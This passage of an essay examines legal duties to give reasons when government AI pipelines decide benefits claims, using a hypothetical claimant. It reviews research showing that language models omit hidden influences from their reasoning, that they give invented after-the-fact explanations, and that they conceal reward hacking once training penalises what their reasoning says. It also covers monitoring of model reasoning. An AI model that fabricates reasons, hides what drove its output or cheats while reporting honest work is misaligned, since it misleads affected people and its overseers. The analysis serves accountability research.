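Some scholars would rely less on explaining individual decisions. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) focuses on whether people accept the authority of those who govern them as rightful. Where an authority cannot feasibly explain every decision, he would accept it instead publishing stable principles about what its model is meant to do and will not do, and giving people a predictable way to contest an outcome and receive a response. He would keep short letters of reasons for decisions with significant consequences, so Ms K would still get one.

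A review could help Ms K more than a better letter, depending on what the reviewer does. An official who recalculated her income from her payslips would find the back pay, however poor the original reasons were. If the official only checked whether the refusal looked reasonable, they would probably confirm it unless Ms K could say what was wrong. A review also doesn't help claimants who believe the first letter and never ask for one.

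Abiri draws on research showing that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities explain them clearly. This is a good argument for plain language, but a clear explanation that was made up might have the same effect. If Ms K had believed the story about her employer's letter, she might have accepted the refusal and lost money she was entitled to. Acceptance is therefore a poor test of whether an authority has met its duty.

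Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes a new doctrine for reviewing government AI. He describes how US administrative law adapted to three earlier upheavals: the railways, the Depression, and the arrival of computers and complex science. Courts could not easily judge whether experts had reached the right conclusions, so they increasingly checked whether agencies had kept records, given reasons and followed the right procedure. Caputo thinks that if courts took the same approach to AI and asked agencies to translate its outputs into conventional reasons, they would invite rationalisation and learn only that an agency could produce a plausible explanation.

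He would replace such explanations with a "Model and System Dossier" that agencies keep for each AI system they rely on. It would cover the system's purpose and role, its data, its test results and known failures, how the agency monitors it, who is responsible for it, and every change made to it. It would also state what the agency can reconstruct about individual decisions. If an update significantly altered outcomes or the factors behind them, the agency would have to give notice and explain the expected effects. Under what Caputo calls "deference to audit", a court would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had met defined audit standards and an independent body had verified this.

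A challenger could still rebut the presumption by proving a specific flaw. But suppose an audit found that the pipeline lost relevant facts in two cases out of a thousand, and the standard allowed five. The authority would have earned deference, and Ms K, whose claim was one of the two, would have to find the error herself. She is entitled to reasons for the decision on her claim, which an audit doesn't provide even if it gives her reasons to trust the system. Caputo's proposal would therefore work better alongside individual reasons than in place of them.

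His suggestions for dealing with invented explanations are more directly useful. He proposes that explanations cite specific evidence, that someone check the citations against the record, and that the agency test claims about what drove a decision against the system's behaviour in similar cases. Ms K's authority could run her claim again with an employer's letter that gave exact dates for the work. If the pipeline still refused her claim, this would be evidence that doubt about the dates had not caused the original refusal. The authority would need to repeat the test several times because the orchestrator's instructions vary.

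### Officials rationalise too

Caputo also raises the objection, against any rule about real reasons, that officials may not know their own. A claims examiner who refuses a disability benefit can write down her reasons, but nobody can verify that they match the thinking that led to the refusal. He cites Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), a classic review of psychological research.

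In one experiment it describes, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later did eight tasks such as naming a detergent. Across the tasks, memorising a related pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box. When the researchers suggested that the words had influenced them, about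 a third agreed that they probably had.

People also reported influences that had no measurable effect. The researchers gave 152 students an extract from a novel in which a baby drowns, and removed a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies. Removing it made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often explain their responses from general ideas about what is likely to cause them, without observing their own thinking. The subagent that drafted Ms K's second letter was in a similar position to the students who had not read the description, in that it had the outcome and some documents and supplied a plausible connection between them.

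In the best-known experiment on choice blindness, from 2005, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs and chose the more attractive face. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. They detected no more than about a quarter of the switches, and when they missed one, they often gave reasons for a choice they had not made. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) draws on such findings to warn that a convincing rationale, whether from a person or a model, does not identify the source of a decision.

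This research has limits. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some participants may have been right that another factor mattered more, and that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Critics objected that several of the studies used unsuitable statistical tests, and a reanalysis of a related study found clear evidence that people had some access to their mental processes.

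*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself. A shopper might correctly report that she had compared the fabric of the four pairs without knowing that their position had affected her judgement. A duty to give reasons mostly concerns the comparison, since it requires the decision-maker to state what she considered and relied on, not everything that influenced her.

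Nisbett and Wilson's own theory also suggests that officials will often be accurate about routine decisions. They expect people to report an influence correctly when it is both noticeable and a plausible cause of the response. An income above a legal limit meets both conditions, so an official's report that she refused a claim for this reason deserves more trust than her assurance that the applicant's accent did not affect how carefully she read the file.

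Most importantly, the experiments on hidden influences do not excuse authorities for misdescribing what they did with the evidence, though they are a good reason not to demand a complete account of anyone's motives. The false assurance about the employer's letter was a misdescription of this kind, not a failure of introspection. An official who wrote the same assurance without opening the envelope could not cite the experiments in her defence, because people generally know whether they have opened an envelope.

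### Can anyone be held to the reason?

Defenders of human decision-making can reply that officials answer for their reasons even when they understand themselves poorly. Brandes quotes Bovens's definition of accountability, under which a person must explain and justify her conduct to others who can ask questions, pass judgement and possibly impose consequences. Ms K's official could face all of this, but a subagent could not in any comparable sense.

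Questioning can reveal what a letter leaves out. In *Pintarich*, the Australian tax case, the officer's own testimony revealed that he had never read the letter. Ms K's official could likewise admit to not having opened the payslips, and that would help Ms K more than any theory about the official's motives. But courts rarely hear witnesses in judicial review, and choice blindness suggests that even a sincere answer about motives can be invented. For a pipeline, a complete trace is better evidence than the subagent's answer to a later question, because that answer would be newly generated text.

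The threat of discipline motivates an official to take care, but also to protect herself. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners about keeping records for accountability. Most of those who had noticed changes in their organisation described them as positive, but some reported that colleagues had adjusted or falsified records. A subagent has no career to protect, though the people who run it do, and a court or regulator can impose consequences on the authority, which may then improve the system. That pressure falls on managers who never saw Ms K's claim, so it is a weaker incentive to get her case right.

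The reply is strongest when applied to later cases. If an official tells Ms K that an employer's letter must give the exact dates of the work, the next claimant can expect the same rule to apply. The official must then follow it, explain why the new case is different, or admit that the rule was bad. Even a reason that the official made up to defend a decision can constrain her later decisions, and knowing this may discourage her from making one up.

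The drafting subagent's letter does not commit the pipeline in this way, and the pipeline might accept an identical employer's letter the next day. The authority could add the new requirement to the orchestrator's instructions, and might then apply it more consistently than a team of officials would. Someone would first have to decide that the requirement was sensible and that the scheme allowed it. It could then be a genuine reason for refusing later claimants, but it would still not be the reason the authority refused Ms K.

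## Do language models state the reasons they acted on?

Researchers can give a language model Ms K's claim repeatedly, starting it afresh each time and changing one detail, such as her surname. They can't do this with an official, who would remember the claim. Researchers have found that models' stated reasons often omit influences that changed their answers. How often this happens depends on the model, the kind of influence, and whether one reads the steps the model wrote before answering or an explanation it wrote afterwards.

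Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated explanation matches what determined its output. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the word differently, calling a step in a model's reasoning faithful if the evidence available at that point supports it. By that definition, a statement that Ms K rents from her sister is faithful if the file proves it, even if it had nothing to do with the refusal. A statement that March counts in full is unfaithful because the back-pay exception contradicts it, though it may be exactly why the model refused her. Checking the evidence for a reason is useful, but it does not establish that the model acted on that reason.

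### Testing an explanation on Ms K's file

Suppose the authority gives Ms K's whole file to one model and asks for a decision with reasons. A tester first runs the unchanged file 100 times, because the same input can produce different outputs. In this invented example, the model overlooks the back-pay exception and refuses the claim in 20 of those runs.

The tester then replaces Ms K's surname throughout the file and changes nothing else. If the model now refuses 35 times out of 100, the surname has probably affected the outcome, since a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 50 such tests. Finally, the tester reads the explanations for the 35 refusals. If the only reason given is that 1,850 is more than 1,800, the explanations omit a factor that probably changed the result.

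The test cannot show which refusals the surname caused. About 20 of the 35 would probably have happened anyway, and all 35 explanations look alike. A claimant who was refused could show that the system treats the two names differently, but not that it would have accepted her own claim under the other name.

The same test works for document order. If the tester moves the employer's letter from the back of the file to the front, refusals might fall from 20 to 5. The letter's position is unlikely to appear in any explanation of why the model refused Ms K. Reliance on a surname could be unlawful discrimination, but a duty to give reasons does not normally cover the influence of document order, which resembles the position of the stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment.

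### What the hint experiments found

Most researchers plant a hint instead of changing a name, because a hint favours a known answer. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. The faithfulness rate is the share of those cases in which the model's text acknowledges the hint.

Turpin and colleagues established the approach in 2023. They arranged worked examples so that the position of the correct answers followed a pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these features systematically changed the answers of the models Turpin and colleagues tested, but that the models' explanations never mentioned them.

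Later experiments used reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes tests of two such models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in only 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

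Young's own study covers 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including DeepSeek-R1. Young put 498 questions to each model, once without a hint and once with each of six hints. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the answer the hint suggested. The working acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not consistently higher for larger models.

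The kind of hint also made a large difference:

| What the hint claimed | Cases in which the working acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question marks this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

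The first two rows are the most worrying for a benefits office because claimants' files often contain earlier decisions and the opinions of doctors or other professionals. An official who follows one of these without thinking should at least say so. Young also describes a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An authority that measures how often a model acknowledges one kind of influence therefore cannot assume the same rate for another. None of these experiments tested whether a model acknowledges the influence of a surname in a benefits file.

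The rates also depend on what researchers count as acknowledgement. When Young used a second method that accepted certain keywords as acknowledgement, the overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor's opinion rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. The stricter method required the working to rely on the hint to reach its answer, while a bare mention of the professor could satisfy the keyword method. Ms K's refusal letter has the same weakness, because it mentions her employer's letter without showing what part, if any, that letter played in the decision.

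### Working, summary and letter

An authority might offer Ms K three kinds of text as an explanation. The working is what the model wrote on the way to its answer. A summary is a shorter version of the working. Suppliers of closed models, which run only on the supplier's computers, may show their customers only the summary. A letter written later is new text that a model produces when asked to explain a decision it has already made.

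A model's final answer can leave out information that appears in its working. Using keywords, Young found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their working but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. That may be too strong, because the models were instructed to select one answer, not to explain what had influenced them. Still, an authority that keeps the answer and deletes the working could lose evidence of what influenced the decision.

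Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested the explanations that models give after answering. They gave three open-weight models 50 requests for lists that each had an expected item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning saying that it should avoid that item. The sentence gave either an extreme reason, such as hatred of humans, or a plausible one, such as the use of Einstein's name by pseudoscientific groups. The expected item appeared in more than 99% of lists before the insertion and in between 7% and 44% after it, depending on the model and the reason.

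The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing. The models acknowledged the inserted thought in only 1% to 18% of cases when its reason was extreme. When the reason was plausible, the rate ranged from 14% for the smallest model to 71% for Qwen3-235B. Otherwise they typically gave an unrelated, respectable reason, such as wanting to include a wider range of fields.

A researcher wrote the decisive sentence, so the rates may differ for thoughts that a model generates itself. The experiment still closely resembles what happened after Ms K's complaint, when the authority asked a model to explain a refusal and received a presentable reason that had played no part in the decision. The authority was in a worse position than the researchers because the drafting subagent had never received the calculation it was supposed to explain.

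Summaries have been tested less, and their reliability would depend on how the supplier produces them. A summary can at best preserve what the working contained, and a summariser that keeps only the main argument could easily drop a passing remark about back pay. An authority that relies on a closed model should find out which of the three texts it is getting, since the supplier may label a summary as the model's reasoning.

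### Training a system to write acceptable reasons

In October 2026, Google reported that a training penalty had accidentally reached its models' written reasoning. The penalty was for reward hacking, which means earning a high training score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

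*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's text, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the model's reasoning might therefore have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

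This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, and at the end the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of the hacks in its working. But in a similar run by Google where training did not take the working into account, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

An authority with good intentions could create the same pressure. Suppose its developers train the model on grades from its lawyers, who mark down any draft decision that refers to a claimant's surname or reveals that the model skipped an enclosure. The model can get a better grade by no longer relying on the surname, or by relying on it without mentioning it. The lawyers cannot tell the two drafts apart, so they cannot grade the honest one higher. The sentences they object to would become rarer either way, and the authority might report this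 as an improvement.

If the authority grades only the letter, the model's working might stay informative. But the model would then be under the most pressure to make the letter look acceptable, and the letter is what Ms K receives. It would be safer for the authority to grade whether the model decided correctly in cases where experts have already settled the answer.

Training can lead a model to write explanations that don't match what it does, even when nobody grades the explanations. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes open-source models trained with a penalty for drifting too far from their original behaviour. The models learned to cheat while their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. The researchers had not expected this.

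Instructions alone may also change the working. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any other current model at controlling what it writes in its working. Even a seemingly harmless instruction to keep the working professional and avoid irrelevant remarks could lead a model that follows it well to omit the remark a court most needs to see.

### The influence of good advocacy

Some influences would not appear in a reasons letter even if everyone involved were honest. Ms K might write to the authority herself, while a neighbour with identical facts has help from an experienced welfare adviser. If the neighbour wins, the letter will give the successful argument without mentioning that the authority would have rejected the same claim if someone had presented it less well.

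*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured this effect. It used 15 appeal cases from the US, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the judges had disagreed, so that each side had a respectable argument. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides. Twenty configurations of these and other models then acted as judges. Each model judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates.

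The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each advocate should have won half the time if its skill made no difference. They measured persuadability as how far an advocate's win rate was from one half. If two advocates meet in *n* cases and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of them, persuadability is |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / (2*n*). It is 0.25 if one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases, and 0.5 if one wins them all.

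Every judge model could be persuaded to some extent. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, averaged over all pairs of advocates. When the strongest advocate met the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. That range was about 66% to 79% for the large closed models, which included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

A decision-maker ought to respond to better arguments, because the right to be heard would be pointless otherwise. There is some evidence that the models responded to legal substance. In all eight comparisons, an advocate that had seen the arguments from the real case beat the same advocate without them, though usually by a small margin. Two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did. But the judge models found GPT-4o the least persuasive and neither graduate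 ranked it last, so the models may have been responding to qualities that the graduates considered unimportant. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges on the same material, and they deliberately chose hard cases. Ms K's claim has a clear answer once someone notices the back pay, so advocacy should affect the outcome less. It would matter more if her employer's letter were ambiguous.

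The order of the arguments mattered too. When the researchers reversed it, between 11% and 58% of results changed. For the large closed models, the range was 11% to 18%, and some of that may be ordinary variation between runs. GPT-5.1 on its low reasoning setting gave its usual answer 89% of the time when it received no arguments. At that rate, two runs could disagree in as many as 20% of cases, so ordinary variation could account for the 14% of its results that changed when the order was reversed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its higher reasoning setting, the same calculation gives at most 6%, but 18% of results changed, so order probably did have an effect.

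Another experiment is closer to a benefits review, in which only the claimant argues. The researchers showed a model its own earlier decision and an argument for the opposite result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its higher setting changed its answer in 55% of trials, compared with 11% when it received the argument without its earlier decision. If Ms K complained to such a model and won, the new letter would probably attribute the change to her argument, but it would not reveal that seeing the first decision had made the model far more likely to change its answer.

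The study measured only outcomes, so it does not prove that the models' written reasons were false. A letter could accurately state the argument a model accepted and still leave out how much the outcome depended on who wrote that argument. The law tolerates the same omission from officials, but an authority can measure this effect in a machine before using it, and then decide whether unrepresented claimants need more help stating their case.

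### When the working is more reliable

The hint experiments may make models' written reasoning look less reliable than it is on other tasks. A model can use a hint to answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything down. But if it cannot complete a long calculation without recording intermediate results, its answer depends on what it wrote.

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written working by cutting the working short or adding mistakes to it and checking whether the answer changes. Young cites work on earlier Claude models which found that the effect varied considerably between tasks. Hao and colleagues' insertions changed most of the answers, which is further evidence that the working can be part of how a model reaches its answer.

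A model can easily average Ms K's three payslips without written working. If she had 36 weekly payslips with irregular hours, a model would be more likely to need written subtotals, which an official could follow to the result. The subtotals would show that the model had included the 600, but they might not show why, because choosing which payments count is a short step that a model can take without writing it down. Written working is therefore most reliable as a record of arithmetic, but benefit disputes often concern which payments to count.

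A model can also translate a problem into a short computer program that produces the answer. The program is then necessarily a faithful account of the calculation. Young notes that this does not extend to open-ended questions that nobody can translate into code, and a program that adds up the wrong payments will produce the wrong average even though it shows the calculation faithfully.

A model's written reasoning can be very useful for supervision even when it is imperfect. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one model to look for cheating by another on programming tasks. Monitoring could be far more effective when the monitor read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs, even if the monitor was the weaker model. An authority could use the same method to find recurring faults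 in its system. Catching most faults over thousands of cases is enough for that purpose, but a duty to give reasons applies to every claimant, including those whose cases the monitor misses.

Newer models also did better in the two families where Young could compare generations. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged 89.9% of the hints that changed its answers, compared with 74.8% for the older DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 68.3%, compared with 56.3% for its predecessor QwQ-32B. Anthropic's figure of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 is not comparable with Young's, because Young used more explicit hints and may have tested an updated version of the model. Young's newest models date from early 2026 and none are closed, so stronger models released since then could do better or worse.

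### What a court could infer from the explanation alone

Suppose a court's only evidence of how the model worked is a generated explanation of why Ms K was refused. If the explanation lists her surname as a factor against her, that is good evidence of a serious problem, because neither the authority nor its developers had any reason to want it listed. The court learns much less if the explanation leaves out her surname.

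How much a missing mention lowers the probability that a surname influenced the decision depends on which text is available. Suppose a surname influenced 100 of 1,000 refusals, and the model mentions a surname only when it had an influence. If the text mentions the surname in 70 of those 100 cases, it doesn't in the other 930 refusals, 30 of which were affected. A claimant whose explanation doesn't mention her surname then has about a 3% chance of having been affected, down from 10%. The table repeats the calculation with rates from the hint experiments, which may not hold for surnames.

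| Text before the court | Share of influences acknowledged | Risk that remains if the text is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 69.7% (average in Young) | 3.3% |
| Final answer | 28.6% (keyword average in Young) | 7.4% |
| Reply to a later question | 5.1% (DeepSeek-R1 with extreme reasons in Hao and colleagues) | 9.5% |

When the reasons were plausible, some of the later replies in Hao and colleagues' experiment were much more open, so the rate in the last row does not apply to all letters. But a court that has only a letter would not know which rate applied, and training on acceptable wording could lower the rate below any the developers had measured.

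Evidence missing from a model's stated reasons is equally hard to interpret. Under *Yusuf*, a court can draw an inference from what a tribunal's reasons leave out, but only because those reasons record what the tribunal thought. A model may use a document without mentioning it, or mention it without using it, so a court could not safely infer from the generated text whether the model used it.

The court can still judge the stated ground on its merits and hold the authority to it. If the explanation misstates the back-pay exception, the refusal rests on an error of law whether or not the model reasoned that way. But a lawful explanation shows the court only that a lawful ground was available.

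The court can also rely on whatever it can check against other documents. For example, it can work out from Ms K's payslips that the authority counted her back pay, without trusting the model. It cannot check the assurance about her employer's letter in this way. The model could have written the same sentence whether it read the letter and misapplied the exception, overlooked the letter, or received only the letter's title in a list.

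## What changes when many agents share one decision?

When an orchestrator divides a case, a fact may never reach the subagent that needs it, as happened to Ms K. Several agents can then also agree on a result without agreeing on any reason for it, and an agent that took no part in the decision can write the explanation.

### How facts get lost between agents

A handover occurs whenever one agent continues from text that another agent wrote. In an orchestrator design, a fact needs two handovers to get from one subagent to another, one into the orchestrator and one out of it. The extracting subagent reported Ms K's back pay to the orchestrator, but the fact was lost in the second handover.

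Suppose a decisive fact has to pass through six handovers between agents, and each handover keeps it 95% of the time. If the handovers are independent, the fact has a 0.95⁶, or about 74%, chance of reaching the end. An authority with 1,000 such claims would lose the decisive fact in about 265 of them, even though each handover looks reliable on its own.

This calculation assumes that a lost fact is never recovered and that every fact must pass through all the handovers. Ms K's remark needed only two handovers to reach the calculating subagent, so at the same rate its chance of arriving was about 90%.

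The assumption of independence matters more. Suppose nine facts in ten always survive and the tenth has a 50% chance of surviving each handover. The average survival rate at the first handover is still 95%. About 90% of facts survive all six handovers, compared with 74% before, but the losses all fall on one kind of fact. If that kind is a remark qualifying a figure, claimants like Ms K will have a problem almost every time, while claimants with simple pay never will.

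In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had chains of six agents rewrite briefs, with each agent receiving only the previous agent's version. Each brief contained twelve invented facts, such as who was responsible for a task and when it was due. After six rewrites by a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts remained in every format tested, equivalent to keeping 99.5% at each handover. With a small 1.5-billion-parameter model, 61% to 82% remained, equivalent to 92% to 97% at each handover. The 95% figure is therefore too low for a strong model that only has to repeat what it receives.

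Ms K's orchestrator had a harder job because it had to decide what each subagent needed. Zeng cites a study of delegated work in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and suggests that accuracy drops this sharply when the stages transform the content or the model is weak.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested chains of eight agents on small text-based games with hidden rules. Each agent played one round and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next agent. With the two strongest models, 89% and 87% of the rules stated correctly in one note were also stated correctly in the next. At those rates, about 50% and 43% of the rules would remain after six handovers if no lost rule were recovered.

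A rule missing from one note appeared in the next about 15% of the time, because each agent played the game itself and could work the rule out again. Ms K's drafting subagent could not recover missing information this way because it never received her payslips.

The games were artificial and the notes very short, so these rates are not a forecast for a benefits office. Liu's more useful finding is that most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When the writer could consult the full record of earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70% and 82% of the loss in the games where these two models had lost most. Asking the writer to revise the old note or keep a list of confirmed rules made little difference.

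Summaries can also keep facts while losing the limits on their use. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 workplace scenarios containing both ordinary facts, such as times and names, and short phrases that limited their use, such as "not confirmed" or "for the coordinator only". The researchers scored how well summaries preserved each, from 0 (lost) to 1 (preserved). In summaries limited to 25 words, the facts scored at least 0.97 with all four models, but the limiting phrases scored between 0.53 and 0.69. Labelling the phrases as instructions instead of context did not reliably protect them.

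Most of those phrases were about who was allowed to learn a fact, whereas Ms K's remark was about how to count one, so the comparison is loose. But her orchestrator similarly kept the figure of 2,250 and dropped the words that limited its use, and the figure looked complete without them.

Later agents are unlikely to repair a mistake like this. In another of Zeng's experiments, using the small model, a program replaced a person's name with a wrong one halfway along the chain. The wrong name remained at the end in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. Nothing else in those messages could have revealed the right name, just as Ms K's official could not have told from the draft that 1,850 was wrong.

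Dividing a file among agents can still be worthwhile, because models use long files imperfectly. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, a 2026 paper, uses the data processing inequality, a result from information theory, to argue that the messages agents produce from a file cannot contain more information about the right answer than the file itself. But the same paper notes that a well-designed team may do better than one model that misses too much of the file.

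*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) proposes a way to measure this trade-off. A developer runs the same step from a summary and again from all the earlier material, then compares the failure rates after adjusting for the added difficulty of the longer text. Ms K's file had six documents, which a current model can easily process at once, so her authority probably gained little accuracy for the risk it took.

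### When agents vote

Developers can also give several agents the same question and adopt the majority's answer, which reduces the effect of one agent's mistake. Suppose Ms K's scheme also requires claimants to live in the authority's area, and three assessor agents each read her whole file. The second agent overlooks the back-pay exception. The third applies it correctly but concludes from an old address on her employer's letter that she lives outside the area.

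| | Lives in the area? | Income within the limit? | Grant the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each agent's own answers are consistent. Two of the three agents find that Ms K lives in the area and two find that her income is low enough, yet two would refuse her. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who studied courts with several judges, called this the doctrinal paradox.

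The authority cannot honestly give Ms K the panel's reason for refusing her, because the panel doesn't have one. If it told her that her income was too high, or that she lived elsewhere, it would contradict what most of the agents found on that point. It could tell her that she failed at least one condition, but then she would not know which one to dispute. The most truthful letter would set out each agent's findings, and Ms K would see that, on each condition, a majority had found in her favour.

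This paradox need not be rare. Suppose a claimant meets both conditions and each of the three agents judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, with all judgments independent of one another. Each agent then votes to grant the claim 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and a majority does so about 70% of the time. The majority finding on any one condition is correct 89.6% of the time, and the majority findings on both are correct about 80% of the time. So in about 10% of such claims, the panel finds that the claimant meets both conditions but still refuses her claim. Three copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, which would make the paradox less common but also defeat the purpose of having three.

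In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no cleverer voting rule can remove the problem entirely. They considered groups that judge at least two propositions and the conjunction of the two, and asked for a rule that meets four requirements:

- It works for any combination of views, as long as each member's own views are complete and consistent.
- It gives every member the same weight.
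- The group's view of a proposition depends only on the members' views of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- The group's views are complete and consistent, so it accepts either each proposition or its negation and never contradicts itself.

They showed that no rule meets all four. Ms K's panel shows why. Exactly two agents accept each of three statements: she lives in the area, her income is within the limit, and she is not entitled to the benefit. A rule that gives agents equal weight and treats statements alike must therefore accept all three or reject all three. Either result is contradictory, because if the rule accepts them, Ms K meets both conditions but is not entitled, and if it rejects them, she fails both conditions but is entitled.

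An authority must therefore give up one of the requirements. It can stop treating the propositions alike by letting the agents vote only on the conditions and deriving the outcome from those votes. Ms K would then get her benefit, and a majority would support every ground in the letter. This is the obvious choice for an authority with a duty to give reasons.

Voting on the conditions has some drawbacks, though. The panel would grant Ms K's claim even though two of its three members thought it should fail. With agents that are right 80% of the time, the method would also wrongly grant about 9% of claims that fail exactly one condition, compared with 7% if the agents voted on the outcome. These drawbacks seem acceptable given that the method would rightly grant 80% of valid claims instead of 70%, but they might not be in a scheme where avoiding overpayment matters more.

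The result can also depend on how a developer divides up the question, even if the developer never considered the effect of that choice. Suppose one agent finds that the scheme counts back pay, a second finds that the employer's letter does not prove there was any, and each sides with Ms K on the other point. A third finds for her on both. She loses two to one if the panel votes on whether her income is within the limit, but wins both votes if it votes separately on the rule and the evidence.

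The authority could instead give one agent the final say, which would produce coherent reasons but turn the other two into advisers. Or it could require unanimity and accept that some questions stay open. Ms K's panel would then settle neither condition, and an official would have to look at her file.

Human tribunals have the same problem. They commonly decide the outcome by majority vote, and in many appeal courts judges who disagree can publish their own opinions. The losing side may find that no single ground had a majority, but they can still read what each judge thought.

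Judges also talk to each other and can adjust their votes. In *Arizona v Fulminante* (1991), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a police informant's evidence of a murder confession was admissible. Justice Kennedy thought the confession was voluntary, which on its own would have led him to uphold the conviction. But because a majority found that it was coerced, he treated that finding as settled, concluded that using the confession had not been harmless, and cast the deciding vote for a new trial.

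An orchestrator could share each agent's findings with the others in the same way. The first agent might report that the address on the employer's letter was out of date, and the third might then change its answer. But if the orchestrator collects only the final votes, it can report to the drafting subagent only that the panel refused the claim by two to one.

### Explaining a result that another agent reached

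A drafting subagent that receives only the vote and the scheme's rules has to choose a ground for the refusal. It might well choose income, because letters refusing housing benefit often cite it. The letter would read normally, and nothing in it would show that the panel had rejected income as a ground.

Some evidence about explanations in multi-agent systems comes from poker. In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play Texas Hold'em against each other and against simple programs with fixed strategies. Before each move, a model had to state its reasons and commit to an action. AI auditors then compared the stated reasons with the move and the state of the game, including an estimate of the strength of the player's hand. The researchers also ran a separate rule-based check. An explanation counted as rationalised if, for example, it contradicted the facts of the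 game or gave an implausible justification.

| Stage of the hand | Explanations checked | Rationalised, according to the AI auditors | Rationalised, according to fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shared cards | 1,533 | 31% | 15% |
| Three shared cards | 411 | 61% | 27% |
| Four shared cards | 291 | 64% | 33% |
| Five shared cards | 192 | 65% | 39% |

The share roughly doubled once there were shared cards and a longer history of bets to consider. Some of this increase may come from the auditors, which the researchers found less reliable in the later stages. The fixed rules have a different weakness, because they flagged every move classed as high-risk and such moves became more common as the hand went on. But even without those moves, the share they flagged rose from roughly 7% before the shared cards to roughly 27% at the end, so riskier play does not explain the whole increase.

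These results apply only partly to casework. Poker players have to guess at hidden cards and at what their opponents will do, whereas a benefits decision involves applying published rules to documents. An explanation that contradicts the state of the game may also still accurately describe what produced the move. But the study gives an authority reason to expect worse explanations in complicated cases, such as one where the claimant has three employers and a disputed address, than in simple ones. Claimants in complicated cases also depend most on the explanation, because they are less able to work out what happened themselves.

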